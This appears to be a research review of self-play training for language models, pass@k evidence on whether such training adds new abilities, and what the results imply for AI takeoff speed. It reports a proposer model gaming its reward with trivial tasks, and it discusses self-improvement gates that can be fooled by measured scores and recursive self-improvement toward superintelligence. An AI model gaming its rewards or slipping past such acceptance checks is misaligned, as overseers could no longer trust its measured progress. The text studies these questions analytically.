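Suppose one round has four equally common types of question and the next has only one of them. Ignoring differences within each type, the divergence is 2 bits and the entropy falls by 2 bits, so the gain is zero. This is correct because the second round adds nothing new, although the data have changed a lot. But random nonsense would have a high gain because it is hard to predict, so a high gain does not show that the new material is useful.

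In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tested, including Absolute Zero. In each case, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a point of the best result possible with hindsight.

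Progress can also stall when a model reuses problems it has already labelled. Yu and colleagues describe a loop of this kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3 to 50.6 percent over three rounds, but further rounds brought little improvement or made the model slightly worse.

### Collapse on fixed tasks

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, removed the proposer and trained small models, mainly Qwen-2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, on fixed tasks. The models wrote solutions to programming problems, and a program rewarded each solution that worked. Training used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely.

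In one diagnostic run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The run used only one random seed, and the readings were noisy. When Lin restarted training from the model saved at step 150, well into the collapse, pass@1 began at 41 percent and fell to zero again. A restart from step 50 ended at 81 percent.

The main experiments chained ten runs of 20 steps, with several seeds. With REINFORCE alone, the 3-billion-parameter model finished at an average of 4.9 percent and the larger one at 11.8 percent. Lin then tried several remedies on the larger model:

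| Method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| Adjustments between runs | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping carried forward the best model from each run and ended the next run three steps past the step at which the previous run had peaked. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. It preserved more of the gains from one run to the next, but accuracy still fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical run. Combining the two methods helped with two seeds, but with the third, the model collapsed in the last run.

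Penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version, a common safeguard, did not help. In a separate test of three 50-step runs, the two runs with different forms of this penalty finished at 8 and 0 percent, compared with 22 percent for the run without it. The larger model had started the diagnostic run at 25 percent. If that figure is comparable, even early stopping and GRPO left the model roughly where it began.

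### Why the loops stall

Huang and colleagues doubt that R-Zero declined mainly because its labels became less accurate. Their smallest model started to get worse when 71 percent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49 percent. Larger models may tolerate more label errors, so this comparison is not decisive. Better evidence comes from loops with exact checks. Absolute Zero also declined in tests by Wang and colleagues, and Lin's models collapsed even though a program checked their work.

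A proposer can also earn its reward without providing useful practice. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that Absolute Zero tends to write trivial problems such as f(x) = x. The proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always gets right, but it loses points for an invalid task, so a trivial one is a safe choice. Valid tasks also enter the pool of examples for later proposals even if they earn no reward. This could explain some of the narrowing, but not the collapse in Lin's experiments, which had no proposer.

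Loss of variety seems to cause some of the damage. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for similar questions, its mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 percent. Wang and colleagues' finding about solution methods is harder to interpret, because variety and accuracy fell together and the loss of variety could be a symptom of the decline.

Liu, Qi and colleagues offer the broader explanation that, without an outside source, these loops eventually run out of information that the model can learn. In a small experiment based on Absolute Zero, they estimated how much reusable structure a model could extract from each round's data. The amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing, and the solver eventually got worse. They caution that their measure, which differs from Wang and colleagues' similarly named one, is not yet widely validated.

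Running out of new information can explain why a model stops improving, but not why it loses abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues argue that further training pushes the model towards answers it already tends to give, so it gradually produces fewer alternatives. This would explain why a decline could follow the plateau.

Lin's results suggest that unstable optimisation can cause a decline by itself. Accuracy fell even though the tasks and the checking program stayed the same, and changing the training method or stopping sooner made the drop smaller. This doesn't prove that the same instability caused R-Zero's decline, since R-Zero already used GRPO and both its questions and its labels changed between rounds. To separate these causes, researchers could rerun R-Zero with correct labels, then with a fixed set of varied questions, keeping the training method the same each time.

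The best explanation for now is probably that several faults reinforce one another. A shortage of useful new problems slows improvement, and continued training then narrows the model or makes it unstable. Wrong labels can make this worse, but it can happen without them.

### Learning from documents and software

If a lack of new material causes the plateau, giving the proposer some should help. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used passages from 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text, and the solver must answer without seeing the passage. As in R-Zero, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time, but the label comes from the document instead of a vote.

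SPICE raised the average scores of four models by 5.7 to 11.9 points on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, improved from 35.8 to 44.9 percent. Liu, Jin and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models, and SPICE did better on all four. When they removed the documents from SPICE, the gains were much smaller.

In SPICE, both the proposer and the solver kept developing. A fixed solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 percent on questions from later proposers. On questions from a fixed proposer, later solvers raised the success rate from 55 to 85 percent. Liu, Jin and colleagues report steady progress over 640 training steps, whereas 15 rounds of R-Zero contain 225 solver steps. The methods differ too much to compare step counts precisely, but SPICE did not show R-Zero's early decline.

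The documents provide new facts, more varied questions, and answers that do not depend on the solver's own vote. SPICE trained on general texts as well as mathematics, which may account for part of its lead in general reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that the documents help overall, but not which of these benefits matters most.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to software. They argue that someone who could use only a Python interpreter might master Python, but would not learn what real software projects contain. Their system therefore trains on existing code repositories. One model plays both roles:

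1. As proposer, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens tests so that they no longer detect the bug.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passed the tests, that the bug makes some of them fail and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
3. As solver, the model receives the broken code and the missing tests, which specify what the repaired code must do.
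4. The system restores the original test files before checking the repair, so the solver cannot succeed by changing them.
5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the model to fix.

If the solver fixes a bug in some but not all of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and −1 if the bug is invalid. A bug that the solver always fixes is therefore penalized nearly as much as an invalid one, which gives the proposer less incentive to create trivial tasks than in Absolute Zero.

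Even with the reward, a proposer simply told to introduce a bug settled on superficial one-line changes. The solver learned more when Wei and colleagues told the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. Continuing to create new bugs also worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds.

The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of fixing problems in real software. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both versions used the same starting model, training settings and software environments, so the comparison with human data is fairer than the one for Absolute Zero. The benchmark problems were written in ordinary language, unlike the self-generated training tasks. But the loop still depended on a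 lot of human work, because people had written the repositories.

Games are another source of tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes using self-play in zero-sum games to train language models to reason. But a game's rules provide far less outside knowledge than documents or software do, and the opponent may share the model's blind spots, as in Go.

Access to outside material does not guarantee lasting improvement. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that agents that learned to use a search engine by answering self-generated questions matched or beat strong agents trained on human-prepared questions. Yet Liu, Qi and colleagues list both it and R-Zero as systems that peaked early and then declined. They argue that a training loop can stop gaining from a fixed way of using outside material, and that the proposer should instead look for information related to the solver's current mistakes.

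An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives this some support. When their loop stopped producing new material, they added outside problems that the model had not already learned and that resembled the ones it was getting wrong. This raised the model's average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7 percent. With the largest budget tested, choosing problems this way worked better than choosing them at random or by difficulty alone.

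## Whether self-trained models gain new abilities that transfer

A self-trained model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. To distinguish between these, researchers give the base model, the version from before self-training, many more attempts at each problem. They test whether a gain transfers by changing the problems.

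Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems that people wrote. The model generates its own solutions, and a program checks the final answers. Proposer–solver systems train their solvers in much the same way, but only one of the sampling studies below tests one.

### How a better model can solve fewer problems

Take an invented set of 100 problems. The base model solves 40 of them half the time and another 40 one time in 50, and it never solves the last 20. After training, it solves 60 problems nine times in ten and never solves the other 40. The table gives the expected number of problems each version solves at least once, which is pass@k as a percentage:

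| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 54.0 |
| 16 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| 256 | 79.8 | 60.0 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants the first answer to be right. But while training made it reliable on 20 of the hard problems, it no longer solves the other 20, so the base model solves about 20 more when both get 256 attempts.

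Comparisons with few attempts can therefore mislead. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did with 16, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. In the invented example, the trained model also solves more problems in two attempts (59) than the base model does in 16 (51), but the base model solves more when each gets 64 attempts.

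### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover on every mathematics benchmark they tried. On one, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

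With enough attempts, a model may guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess would almost never pass all the tests.

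*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same kind of test on Absolute Zero, the system that sets and solves its own coding tasks, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The self-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts and worse when given many, though the drop with many attempts was not statistically significant. They suggest that the proposer's changing tasks help to preserve variety, but this is a guess based on only two small models. They found no sign that Absolute Zero had learned to solve problems that its base model could not.

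By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had. Because the solutions came from another model, the trained model could learn methods it would hardly ever have produced by itself.

### Can training reach an answer that has zero probability?

Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that Absolute Zero cannot escape its base model's limits. Let pₜ(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a particular question after t updates. They represent each update as

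pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · w(y) / Z,

where w(y) is larger for answers that earn more reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If pₜ(y) is zero, multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. A model that starts with zero probability on every correct answer will therefore never find one, however long it trains.

The reasoning is valid, but its premise almost never holds, because language models normally give some probability to every possible next token and therefore to every finite answer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The Invisible Leash?*, the paper that Chae and colleagues built on. An early version of their subtitle said that such training "may not escape its origin", which they later softened to "may or may not". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, in practice, researchers should ask what a model can solve with a large but finite amount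 of computation.

Chae and colleagues have a second version of the argument, which covers answers that are merely very unlikely. They conclude that the total probability of these answers stays negligible because each update can multiply it by at most some constant. But these increases can compound over many updates. If the constant is 1.1, then 100 updates could raise a probability of one in a million to 1.4 percent.

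The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas a network that improves at one step can use that improvement in many answers. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so all of 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems makes each step 90 percent reliable, the chance of a complete solution rises to 12 percent, and at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 87 percent of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, though some people would call this greater reliability rather than a new ability, since the base model could already do each step some of the time.

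### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 method, was meant to produce gains of this kind through much longer training on many types of task. It penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version, and periodically updates that version so that learning can continue. Its developers reported that the trained model solved problems that the base model failed even after many attempts.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later compared two ProRL models with their base model, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. The other models they tested also lost more questions than they gained.

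The results behind these totals varied widely by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96 percent on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on one attempt and the base model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the base model 40 percent. On three other tasks, the first ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. The training therefore expanded what the model could solve on some tasks, but overall the model lost more than it gained.

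Some apparent discoveries come from how researchers run the test. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models, including the second ProRL model, with their base models. The base models already reasoned at length before answering and often ran out of tokens. On the problems where training had helped most under a 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68 percent and the base models 44 percent. With a 64,000-token limit, the base models scored 80 percent.

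Yang separated the effects of finishing in time, being right more often, and solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts. On each of four test sets, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points to a model's score, after subtracting the problems it lost. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that at first only a trained model had solved. Only five of these successes held up after further sampling and a reading of the answers.

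A language model then looked for the step that led a trained model to the correct answer where its base model had failed. It found such a step in 26 cases, and in all 26 the base model had written the same step in at least one other attempt. The base model had often stated the step even in wrong answers but failed to follow it through.

The prompt can also lower the base model's score. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the success rate at 192 attempts by 36 points, on a measure that also required sound reasoning. However, the prompt had discouraged the base model from thinking at length. Training mostly reversed that effect and did not take the model beyond what the base model could do in its normal thinking format.

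### When the trained model stays ahead

Other results are stronger evidence of new abilities. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal specifications for programs, and a checker tested each one. Of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that its starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved, when each had up to 256 attempts per problem. The trained model did better with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. The starting model was still improving as attempts increased, so it might solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

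*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changes the training objective to give more weight to problems the model rarely solves. In most of its experiments, the trained model still outperformed the base model at very large k, especially when training did not go on too long. The usual loss of coverage may therefore be largely due to the usual training objectives.

*PRISM* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its initial success rate was zero. A measured rate of zero is weak evidence that the model could not already solve a problem, since even 1,024 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3 percent.

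Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided much of this uncertainty by building a small artificial language whose training data they controlled completely. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters, such as *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. They first trained a model on random chains of single replacements and their reversals. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a given letter, rewarding it only for the right final letter in the right format.

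The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning *bae* directly into *a*. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, so a short experiment would have missed them.

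The model came to rely mostly on valid shortcuts, even though the reward did not check whether each replacement was valid. A simpler method, much like STaR, retrained the model only on its successful answers. The model learned faster at first with this method, but then stalled and produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that this method copies everything in a successful answer, including its mistakes. GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages habits that are more common in failures.

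Self-generated training could turn existing skills into better procedures, but only if the model had learned suitable skills beforehand. When the initial training data contained few sustained chains of reductions, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. It did no better when Abdulsalam and colleagues raised the total number of reductions without putting more of them in sequence.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. At four levels where removing one gate at a time made the solution too long, the model learned through reinforcement learning to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits, respectively, within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut.

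In both experiments, the starting models couldn't solve the problems because of the token limit. With more tokens, they might have solved some of them the long way. The new ability is taking a shortcut, which is still a gain, since people also get better at mathematics by learning to do long derivations in a single step.

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning adds few new solutions on mathematics problems that a base model already handles fairly well, and can add more on tasks where the model starts out weak. They don't support a fixed limit on what training can add, but they also don't show that it can keep adding abilities indefinitely, and Wu and colleagues saw some early gains disappear as training continued.

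### When the problems change

A model can make real gains that still depend on the kind of problem it practised. The 2024 paper *Progress or Regress?* introduced the term "self-improvement reversal" for one form of this. According to Lin's summary, repeated rounds of post-training raised pass@1 but reduced the variety of answers and made the models worse on unfamiliar types of problem. The models improved mainly on easier problems.

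Lin looked for something similar in models trained on Python programming tasks. After three training runs, a model trained with plain REINFORCE scored 45.6 percent on new Python problems of similar difficulty and 17.8 percent on C++ problems. A version that adjusted its training between runs scored 32.1 percent on Python and 24.3 percent on C++. The plain REINFORCE model was better at Python but apparently worse at C++, though the margins of error for C++ overlap. Lin didn't include the untrained model in the comparison, so it's unclear whether training helped or harmed C++ ability.

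Lin concludes that the gains also failed to carry over to harder problems and to prompts in other languages. The paper omits the summary of scores for the harder problems. In the other languages, every model scored about zero, including a much larger one with no extra training, so that test cannot show whether the gains transferred.

Yang's results are more encouraging. The 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1 percent of the data for nearly all those with a published training mix. All 16 models whose base models usually finished within the token limit used in training became more reliable at physics, by an average of 3.2 points. The gain therefore transferred to another subject, although it consisted almost entirely of using known steps more reliably.

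Pretraining data may include a public benchmark or something close to it, so new problems provide a separate test. Yang used 276 recent contest problems, some published after all the models had been released. Where the base model already finished at least 90 percent of its answers, training improved reliability by an average of 8.1 points. Memorised answers alone can't easily explain this gain, although the older problems in the set could account for part of it.

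Changing how a problem is presented can lower a model's accuracy more than changing the problem itself. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. An exact solver supplied the rewards, so neither self-play nor a faulty judge can explain the results. The best model chose a best move 73 percent of the time when the prompt described the board in words, and 44 percent when the prompt showed the same board drawn with text characters. Replacing X and O with other symbols caused a smaller drop.

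The models also made little use of symmetry. When a tic-tac-toe board is rotated, the best moves rotate with it, but the best model chose matching moves only about 57 percent of the time. Many positions have several equally good moves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. The rate was nearly the same for boards the model had trained on as for boards that Nagar and Tan had kept out of training along with all their rotations and reflections.

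The models had learned more than the answer format. When Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to use the required format, the models chose a best move at most 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 76 percent after training. Training also helped on boards the models had not trained on. But the skill depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board, and testing only on new boards in the usual format would not have exposed this brittleness.

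In the circuit experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, learned shortcuts transferred better. Qwen3-4B used two of them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were needed, although the variable names differed each time. It also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in seven of nine circuits, a shortcut that neither the demonstrations nor the reinforcement learning had required. Because that shortcut closely resembled the ones the model had practised, the result is evidence of transfer to related problems, not to a new field.

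### What frontier systems can show

The models in these experiments are small, and the largest systems can do things that would have seemed impossible for them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI can clearly produce mathematics that no human had produced.

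We cannot tell from the proof how much self-generated training contributed. Claude had also learned from vast amounts of human writing, and Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. To isolate the contribution of self-generated training, researchers would have to compare Claude with a version of the same pretrained model that had none, giving it the same proof checker and human guidance. They would also have to give that version as much computation for search as Claude had used for training and search combined.

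## What the evidence implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Self-generated training could affect it because a system that makes its own data does not have to wait for people to supply examples. In 2017, after only 36 hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. This started an argument about whether self-play could produce such rapid progress in other fields.

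### The AlphaGo Zero debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a sudden jump in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast takeoff. Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero trained without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, had a simpler design than its predecessors and played better. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far out of reach. Yudkowsky noted that this happened without recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in an AI's ability helps to produce the next.

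Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But people also knew the rules of Go and still took centuries to learn to play well. He asked why an AI couldn't quickly absorb the facts people had already discovered, if progress elsewhere was going to be slow because facts about the world are hard to discover.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computers have long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, but most real problems require complicated combinations of tools. Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and the only arguable example at the time was the human brain.

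Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, noted that much of the argument also fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple standard design with a lot of compute beat more specialised programs. By Hanson's own test, this result favours Yudkowsky. Hanson had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too long.

Language models, however, started by learning from a vast amount of human knowledge. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question, because pretraining shows that AI can absorb what people have written very quickly, but it doesn't show how fast AI can learn things that nobody has written down. Without human games to learn from, AlphaStar scored below StarCraft's "very easy" bot. The history of Go also fits Hanson's view better, because DeepMind's rapid progress did not give it a lasting lead. Open-source programs such as KataGo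 reached superhuman strength with much the same method.

### A simple model of repeated improvement

Suppose that the first round of self-training adds g points on some open-ended scale of ability, and that each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain approaches

g / (1 − r).

If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. With g = 3, the total gains are:

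| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 26.4 | 60.0 | 171.8 |
| Limit | 6 | 30 | none | none |

After two rounds, a loop that will stop improving at 30 points is only 0.6 points behind one that will never stop improving. Few benchmarks could reliably detect that difference, so a good start is weak evidence of how far a loop will improve.

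Takeoff could be fast even with r below 1, because the model measures progress per round, not per month. If each round takes a week and human ability is 10 points above the starting level, the loop with r = 0.9 passes human ability in the fourth week and nearly stops improving about 20 points above it. Self-play in Go probably works like this, with gains that shrink as play improves but become small only after the program is far stronger than any person. Conversely, a loop with r = 1.1 would be slow if each round took ten years.

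Real training loops do not have a constant r. R-Zero's two-model version gained 0.3 points in its second round and 0.7 in its third, then lost 2.6 in its fourth. No positive r can produce a loss. The constant-r model is mainly useful for asking what would keep r high.

### Whether the judge keeps up

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models how the generation–verification gap changes during training. A language model writes several answers to a problem, scores them itself, and trains on the one it selects. Sun and colleagues use the probability the model gives to each answer to measure the uncertainty of its ordinary answers and of its selected ones. The gap, G, is the difference between these two uncertainties.

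They assume that a larger gap drives faster learning. The solver's uncertainty falls at a rate αE and the judge's at a rate βE, where E = kG − b and α is greater than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially:

G(t) = G∞ + δ · e^(−k(α−β)t),

where G∞ = b/k is the gap that remains at the end and δ is the part that training can close. The solver's total improvement is

αδ / (α − β) = δ / (1 − β/α).

This is the geometric formula again, with g = δ and r = β/α. By the time the solver closes the initial gap, the judge has improved by β/α times as much, which leaves a smaller gap to close, and so on. If the judge improves half as much as the solver, the total gain is twice the initial usable gap. If it improves nine-tenths as much, the total gain is ten times that gap. If the judge improved as fast as the solver, the gap would never close, but the model's assumptions exclude this case.

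Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten rounds of training on mathematics problems. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90 percent of the variation in uncertainty and in the gap. The model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent in competition mathematics and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent in school mathematics.

The good fit supports the theory only modestly, because an exponential curve fits almost any smooth process that levels off. A model's uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of its ability, since sharpening can raise its confidence in wrong answers.

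When Sun and colleagues tested outside help by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3, final accuracy in competition mathematics rose by another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. In school mathematics, where self-training had already brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's level, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training made little difference.

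### Fresh problems and room to learn

Even with a judge that keeps up, the problems have to stay useful. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that the proposer and the judge both have to improve with the solver, the loop needs new information from outside, and the model's capacity has to grow. A model of fixed size with a fixed amount of thinking time can extract only so much from its data. It can't tell problems that are too hard from noise, and it has nothing left to learn from easy ones. On this view, r depends partly on whether developers keep adding parameters or computation, so a plateau in a small model with a fixed budget may be weak evidence about a larger effort.

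Recent experiments with much stronger models also show uneven gains. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn from experience without changes to the underlying models' parameters. After each set of games, an agent studied what had happened and wrote notes, strategies and software tools for later copies of itself. In chess against a limited version of Stockfish, Claude Fable 5 started at 37.5 percent and averaged 73.3 percent over the last five of 20 rounds. In Go on a 5×5 board, it improved from 20 to 80 percent against opponents like those it had practised on, and from 0 to 50 percent against stronger ones.

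GPT-5.6 Sol improved fastest per dollar on the board games, gaining the equivalent of 298 percentage points per $1,000 before it levelled off, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5. But Fable reached a higher final level. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. No single value of r could describe a model across all these tasks. The fitted curves also can't show that learning must level off, because Singh and colleagues chose a formula with a built-in ceiling.

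### Arguments that improvement must stop

Several papers from 2026 try to prove limits on self-improvement. Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* argued that a model must degenerate as the share of outside data in its training approaches zero, so self-training could not lead to an intelligence explosion. Web Directions' *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* replies to people who took this as proof that AI cannot improve itself. The theorem covers a closed loop, which the essay calls "a system nobody is building", whereas working systems use game rules, tests or proof checkers. Zenil had also stated this restriction.

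Zenil and two co-authors later revised the paper and weakened the theorem. The first version claimed that variety falls by some minimum amount in every round, which they now call too strong. They also show that the share of outside data can approach zero without leaving lasting error if it falls slowly enough. In their simple model, if the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the initial error remains after 99 rounds. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half the initial error never goes away.

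The revised paper's better argument is that an intelligence explosion would involve moving into new fields, which lack a fixed definition of success like the one in chess. A system studying an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which experiments would distinguish between explanations. It therefore has to improve its own tests, and it needs some way to know that the new ones are better.

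A small experiment shows how a training loop can fail to detect that it isn't improving. Learners had to predict sequences of bits produced by 48 hidden programs. After 14 rounds of training on its own predictions, one learner was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Learners that received independently checked observations reached 99 and 100 percent. Every learner agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so agreement could not distinguish the failed learner from the successful ones. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because only the successful learners received new facts.

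Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change an AI proposes to itself. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if the proposed programs can be arbitrary. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so either decision is a mistake. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code does not make such a gate possible.

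Time limits do restore it, but only for the measured score. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly for a test's time limit, so it scores 0. An update makes it solve one task quickly and eight slowly, and fail the tenth. Its measured score rises to 1 while its true score falls from 10 to 9. The gate accepts this update and four more like it, because each raises the measured score. The program then solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Nobody attacked the gate, and occasional tests with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

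Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. A loop can make a lot of progress even if its gate sometimes errs. Their results also leave open what a gate could achieve with human help.

How quickly a system can safely improve itself may depend on the method it uses to decide which changes to accept. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares classifiers, which estimate whether a change is safe, with verifiers, which establish it. If safe and unsafe changes look alike, a classifier must reject a growing share of good changes to keep the total risk low over a long series. When the permitted risk per change falls quickly enough, this limits the total benefit. A sound verifier accepts no unsafe changes, so it can keep approving good ones without adding to the total risk.

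Other arguments concern what a system can know about itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) build on John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They hypothesize that an AI needs an adequate description of its own workings to keep improving itself, and they find no evidence that current language models have one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot, in general, certify from the inside that it or its successor is generally intelligent.

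An AI could help build a better one without fully understanding itself or certifying anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one program to rewrite its own code. Several AI agents could do it with human researchers and automatic tests, as long as each round of improvements makes the next easier.

Chen, Wang and Qu describe a result that a finite series of internal revisions cannot raise a system to a higher class of computational power without outside help. They conclude that recursive self-improvement is not the same as unlimited self-improvement. This distinction is useful, but human researchers presumably face the same limit and have still improved their tools enormously. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) answers the related objection that computation creates no information. It argues that computation can create structure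 that a learner with limited computing power can use, as it did in AlphaZero's games.

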